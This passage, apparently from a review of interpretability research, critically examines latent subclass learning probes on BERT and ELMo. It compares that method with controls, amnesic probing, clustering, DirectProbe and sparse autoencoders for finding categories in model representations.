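BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the others, show a similar sensitivity to position. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, found that one head in the English model links an adjective to its noun when the two are at most two positions apart, while another does so at longer distances. Annotators treat both cases as a single relation. Position doesn't explain everything, though, because the best single head finds the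 right word for objects 85% of the time, compared with 39% for guessing the most common distance. If BERT divides relations by distance internally, an LSL probe may well do the same, and its subclasses would then be real features of the encoder but not grammatical categories.

### Phrase types

The phrase-type results look like basic syntax. The nPMI scores show that the BERT-large probe groups full clauses together (S, SINV and TOP in the treebank's notation), and does the same with phrases that begin with a question word such as "which". Another group contains verb phrases, prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses, which Michael and colleagues describe as phrases that take subjects.

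These groups are open to doubt. TOP marks the root of a syntax tree and normally covers the same words as the clause directly below it. When it does, the probe gets identical input for both labels and cannot separate them. The description "phrases that take subjects" fits prepositional phrases badly. Phrases in that group also tend to begin with a verb, preposition or conjunction followed by its complement, and the probe may have picked up that pattern.

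More generally, the yes/no task gave these probes little guidance. BERT-large had the highest accuracy, at 61%, and the other contextual encoders got 58% to 60%. The clusters may therefore owe more to whatever differences the regularisers could exploit than to the task. The F1 scores are not reassuring either, since BERT-large scores .35, barely above the .34 of the lexical baseline, which puts nearly everything into one cluster.

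### Semantic roles

The semantic role results are the hardest to interpret. The gold labels come from PropBank, which numbers the core participants of each verb. ARG0 is usually the one who acts and ARG1 the one affected, but the meaning of higher numbers varies by verb. The probes have a diversity of 22.35 with ELMo and 18.70 with BERT-large, compared with 8.73 for the gold labels.

To see where the extra subclasses come from, Michael and colleagues look at individual labels in BERT-large. ARG0 has a precision of .52 and a recall of .17, and ARG1 has .50 and .09. The low recall means that the probe spreads each label over many subclasses, and the higher precision means that those subclasses contain relatively little else. They conclude that the encoder divides core roles more finely than PropBank does. That would fit schemes such as FrameNet, which give the ARG0 of "buy" and the ARG0 of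 "teach" separate names. But in random clusters, a label's precision equals its share of the data, and ARG1 is the most common role, so its .50 may be only moderately better than chance.

F1 can understate how much more the encoders capture about roles than the lexical baseline does, because it favors having few clusters. The baseline scores .26, against .24 for ELMo and BERT-large, but it uses fewer than three effective subclasses. If its precision of .19 is the chance level, as its near-zero nPMI suggests, then a single big cluster would score about .32, higher than any encoder, while nineteen equal random clusters would score about .08. BERT-large has roughly nineteen clusters and scores three times as high as that. Its precision is also higher than the baseline's, at .37, and ELMo's is .40.

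Word position is a serious alternative explanation for the role clusters. The probe separates ARG0 from ARG1, but ARG0 usually comes just before the verb and ARG1 just after it. The probe also separates modal verbs and negation, which are recognizable from a few words such as "will" and "not". Everything else, from ARG2 upwards to expressions of time and place, falls into one large group, whose members are often prepositional phrases or subordinate clauses later in the sentence. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and add that supervised systems make similar errors, partly because PropBank distinguishes between arguments and modifiers that can be very close in meaning.

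The diversity regulariser might also have produced the fine divisions by itself, since it rewards the probe for using all 32 subclasses. The coreference task, in which the probe predicts whether two phrases refer to the same thing, gives some idea of how likely this is. It has only one gold category, "yes", yet the contextual encoders produce about 14 to 16 effective subclasses. Michael and colleagues present this as evidence that LSL finds fine structure even when the data have only binary labels. But the task has no roles to divide and still produces a similar number of subclasses, so high diversity is not evidence of a finer set of roles.

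The lexical baseline is partial evidence that the regularisers do not force a probe to make many subclasses. It had the same regularisers but produced only 1.60 effective subclasses on coreference. The comparison is more informative on coreference than on the other tasks because the lexical probe answered 78% of the yes/no questions correctly, close to ELMo's 80%. On dependencies, phrase types and roles it got 46% to 50%, so its low diversity there may mean only that it learned nothing. Even the 78% is hard to interpret, since Michael and colleagues balanced positives and negatives only "where possible" and do not give the proportions for each task.

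The TAC relations, which connect entities such as a company and its founder, support the same reply. Their gold labels have a diversity of 24.78, but no encoder's probe exceeds 3.87. The regularisers seem to use only distinctions that the probe can extract from the vectors. There were evidently many such distinctions for semantic roles, but they could concern the verb, the length of the argument or its distance from the verb as easily as the role. Comparing the subclasses within ARG0 with the finer labels of VerbNet or FrameNet would help to decide whether they reflect the role. A close match would support Michael and colleagues' reading, particularly if it held among arguments at the same distance from their verbs.

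## Checking an induced category and choosing a method

A subclass full of people suggests that the encoder represents people as a group, but it could have other causes. For example, the words alone might be enough to produce it, or the probe might have started from lucky random weights. Most of these explanations can be tested, and Michael and colleagues ran about half of the tests in the table.

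### Testing the cluster

| Test | Explanation it would rule out | Reported in the LSL paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical baseline | The words produce the category without any context | Yes |
| Repeated runs | The category depends on the probe's random starting weights | Yes, five runs |
| Several encoders | The data and the probe produce the category whatever the encoder | Yes, five encoders |
| Small hidden layer | A powerful probe constructs the category itself | Yes |
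| Untrained encoder | The encoder's architecture produces the category without any learning | No |
| Shuffled yes/no labels | The regularisers produce the category whatever the task | No |
| Shuffled gold labels | Clusters of these sizes would match the gold labels equally well by chance | No, but nPMI corrects for chance |
| Intervention on the encoder | The encoder contains the category but makes no use of it | No |

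Comparing the encoders is useful because all the named-entity probes had the same phrases, yes/no labels and regularisers, so the data alone cannot explain why ELMo's PERSON cluster was so much cleaner than BERT's. The main patterns in the nPMI scores also appeared in all five repeated runs, which is reassuring.

The tuning runs support the worry that a small hidden layer discards finer distinctions. The layer size that was enough for the yes/no question sometimes left a fully supervised probe far below its best accuracy. Michael and colleagues leave repeating the analysis with a larger layer to future work, which would show how much the clusters depend on layer size.

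To test an untrained encoder, a researcher would keep the architecture, replace the trained weights with random ones and train the same LSL probe on its representations. The lexical baseline is only a partial substitute because it contains no information about word order. An untrained BERT has some because it adds a position vector to every word, and an untrained ELMo still mixes each word with its neighbours. This difference matters most for dependencies and semantic roles, where word order is the main rival explanation. If an untrained encoder also separated ARG0 from ARG1, the separation would be weak evidence about what BERT had learned.

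Shuffling the yes/no labels would test whether the task affects which subclasses the probe finds. The probe could learn nothing general from random labels, but the regularisers would still push it to divide its inputs into subclasses. If people still formed a cluster, that would suggest that the encoder's representations separate them from other entities, but that the entity question had not led the probe to the distinction. This test matters most for the phrase-type clusters, because their probes did little better than guessing on the yes/no task. It would also show how many subclasses the regularisers create by themselves, which is the main uncertainty about the fine-grained semantic roles.

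Shuffling the gold labels requires no training. The researcher keeps the clusters, reassigns the gold labels among the phrases at random, and recomputes B³. Repeating this many times gives the chance score for clusters of those sizes, which makes it much easier to compare coarse clusterings with fine ones. Comparing the clusters with surface features such as length, capitalisation and distance from the verb is also useful. Michael and colleagues suggest such a comparison for the TAC relations, whose clusters they found hard to interpret.

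### Does the model use the category?

A category could pass every test of the cluster and still play no part in the model's predictions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with encoders trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the encoder choose an answer. They then trained a probe on other sentences to tell past tense from present.

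The probe was right 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did about equally well on encoders trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, for which tense might have been useful. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising verbs, because none of its test verbs appeared in its training data. Much of the information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When the encoders started from random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%, still above chance.

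Ravichander and colleagues found the same result in an artificial task without pretrained embeddings, so such embeddings could not have caused it. The encoder had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and they inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" did not affect the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller encoders retained less of this information.

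The experiments show that a successful probe cannot settle whether BERT's categories are useful to it. They don't show that the categories are useless, because these encoders were much simpler than BERT and had a narrower task. BERT learns to predict missing words, and almost any property of a sentence might help with that.

An intervention gets closer. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Their procedure has four steps:

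1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors so that they no longer vary in the directions the classifier used.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and compare its accuracy with the original.

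Any damage to the vectors might hurt performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions as a control.

A linear probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy and the end with 83%, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But removing either property slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3%. Removing named-entity information lowered it to 83.1%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 92.6%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

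In this version of the experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries did reduce accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9% for starts and 56.2% for ends. All these figures come from interventions at the end of the model, so they show only that the final prediction step hardly depends on phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process the boundaries at an earlier stage.

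The named-entity result is encouraging for LSL, but it doesn't show that BERT uses the distinction between people and dates. About 86% of the words in the data were not part of any entity, so the procedure also removed the distinction between entities and everything else, which an LSL probe is given as its yes/no label. A better test for LSL would keep that distinction and remove only what separates members of the PERSON cluster from other entities. If BERT then got worse at predicting words that depend on someone being a person, and removing random directions did less damage, that would be good evidence that BERT uses the category. The researcher would first have to choose a layer, because the LSL probe mixes all of them.

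### Other ways to find categories

LSL is one of several methods for finding categories in a model's representations. These methods differ in how much labelled data they need and what they are good for.

| Method | Labels needed to form the categories | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| LSL | One yes/no label | To find divisions within a chosen domain, including types of relation between two phrases |
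| Free clustering | None | To explore a model without a particular question |
| Clustering constrained by labels | All the gold labels | To see which known categories are close together or scattered |
| Sparse autoencoder | None | To study inputs with many properties at once, especially if a trained autoencoder already exists for the model |

All four still need gold labels or human judgement to interpret the result.

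#### Free clustering

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, clustered about 210,000 words from news sentences by their vectors in BERT's last layer, setting the number of clusters to 1,000. Three annotators examined a random sample of 279 clusters and found 243 (87%) meaningful. People are good at seeing themes in lists of words, so it would help to know how often they find random groups meaningful.

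Some of the clusters would appear in few annotation schemes. Decimal numbers split into percentages and sums of money. Another cluster combined words for female relatives with "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny", even where the sentence didn't indicate the person's sex. LSL could miss this cluster if its yes/no question led the probe to ignore gender. Dalvi and colleagues similarly criticize LSL, arguing that its reliance on a supervised task affects which concepts it finds.

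The annotators used 174 different labels, of which 152 were semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and only one syntactic. This seems to support Michael and colleagues' complaint that free clustering mostly finds differences in words and their meanings. But before clustering, Dalvi and colleagues had removed closed-class words, such as articles and prepositions, which carry much of the grammar. And in 30% of all 1,000 clusters, at least 90% of the words had the same part-of-speech tag. With nine broader tags, the share of such clusters rose to 50%.

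Free clustering can therefore find parts of speech, but it is less clear whether it can find larger grammatical structures, since only 6% of the clusters matched a type of phrase. Clustering individual words cannot directly reveal types of relation between words, such as subject and object. LSL has an advantage here because its inputs can be pairs of words.

A good match with human categories doesn't require a sophisticated encoder. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They clustered the items' vectors from more than 40 language models into as many clusters as there were human categories, and scored the match with adjusted mutual information, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

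The models' input embeddings, which contain no context, scored about .45 on average, and the best layer of each model scored about .55. The second figure is slightly inflated because Shani and colleagues chose the layer by the same score. BERT-large reached .60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size, and the much older static embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe did about as well as the best layers of recent models. Context probably adds little when the items are isolated nouns. Even so, a lexical baseline is essential, because a study of the recent models alone might have attributed the categories to model size or training when simple word statistics can produce them.

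Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training. Agreement with the human categories rose from near zero to about .45 in the first 100,000 steps. A similar series could serve the same purpose for LSL as an untrained encoder and also show when a category appears.

The models' categories matched people's better than their measures of typicality did. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the similarity between an item's vector and that of its category's name correlated only weakly with such judgements, below 0.2 for most models. An LSL cluster might have the same weakness. Its B³ score measures only which phrases belong together, so it can be high even if the encoder doesn't represent how typical each member is.

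#### Clustering constrained by labels

*DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) uses gold labels to study the shape of a representation. Each example starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the region spanned by the merged cluster would overlap a cluster with a different label. If it ends with exactly one cluster per label, a linear classifier can separate the labels in the training data. For 17 parts of speech, four of the five encoders gave 17 clusters, while RoBERTa-large gave 1,487.

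The distances between clusters also show which labels a classifier is likely to confuse. Zhou and Srikumar grouped the pairs of labels by whether the distance between them was small, medium or large. On a task about relations between nouns, 20 of the 45 pairs were in the small-distance group, and these accounted for 93% of the best classifier's errors.

DirectProbe cannot discover a category, because every cluster has its label from the start, but it could help explain an LSL result. For example, BERT's LSL probe tended to group people with places and nationalities, which might reflect either the encoder or the probe's small hidden layer. If DirectProbe also found these labels unusually close together in BERT, the encoder would be the more likely cause.

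#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to represent a vector with a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers hope that individual features will correspond to recognisable concepts. A word can activate several features at once, while LSL gives each input a single subclass.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, tested this hope on grammar. They used an existing SAE with 131,072 features for Llama-3-8B (2024) and a corpus annotated with 17 parts of speech. For each part of speech, they trained a linear probe on the features and ranked the features by how strongly each counted towards that class. They then took features from the top of the list until 95% of the words in the class activated at least one of them.

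No part of speech corresponded to a single feature. The selected groups contained 498 different features in total, and a classifier that used only these was about as accurate as one that used the full set (.87 against .88). When Bondielli and colleagues replaced all 498 with random features, accuracy fell to .24. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, much as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. The probe's accuracy on these labels was .54, against .88 on the real ones, so memorisation explains only part of its success.

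The groups worked less well as categories. On new text from the same corpus, they were nearly always active on words of the right class, but often on other words too. Bondielli and colleagues measured this with a distinctiveness score, which is 1 if a group is active only on its own class and about .06 if it is equally active on all of them. The average was .27. The selection method may have contributed to this low score, since a feature active on almost every word can easily reach the 95% target.

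The SAE features did not contain more information than the vectors they came from. The same kind of probe scored .92 on the model's raw vectors and .88 on its input embeddings. The SAE's advantage is that it divides the information into parts a researcher can inspect separately. Bondielli and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison across 113 classification tasks, in which probes on SAE features did not consistently outperform simple baselines.

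The groups remained active on new text, but they may not be stable across SAEs. The study used only one SAE, on one layer of one model, and a second SAE trained on the same vectors from different random weights might divide parts of speech differently. Comparing five runs, as in LSL, would be a sensible minimum here too. The study also included no interventions, so it does not show whether Llama uses these features to process grammar.

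Natural language autoencoders, which Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, learn without supervision to produce written explanations of a model's internal activity instead of numbered features or clusters. These explanations are easier to read than a list of cluster members, but they can sound convincing when they are wrong, so they need independent checks. They also do not divide a dataset into categories, so a researcher would first have to sort them into groups to compare them with gold labels.

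### What became of LSL

Researchers still cite LSL, but a search of preprints from 2024 onwards found none that applied it to a current language model. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) is a typical example, citing LSL as related work but using a different method. Xiong looks for a direction in the model's vectors for each of many attributes, such as "can fly" or "has fur", and treats a concept as the region where all of its attributes apply. With Llama-3.1-8B, this method predicted which animal terms were subtypes of others with an F1 of 77%, compared with 47% for random directions.

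Regions of this kind can overlap or lie inside one another, so "eagle" can be part of "bird", whereas each input belongs to only one LSL subclass. But Xiong's method needs a yes/no label for every attribute, which GPT-4o supplied, while LSL needs only one such label for the whole domain.

Michael later derived semantic roles from data in which annotators described who did what to whom in ordinary questions and answers, instead of choosing from a list of roles. As in LSL, the categories emerge from simpler annotations, but Michael studied the roles themselves rather than what an encoder represents about them.

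Nothing in the LSL probe is specific to ELMo or BERT, so it should be usable on newer models. However, models such as Llama process text from left to right, so the vectors for a phrase contain no information about the words that follow it. If a sentence begins with an unfamiliar name, an LSL probe given only the name's vectors cannot use the following verb to tell whether the name refers to a person or a company. The probe could then fail to separate the two because of where the researcher took the vectors, even if the model makes the distinction a few words later.
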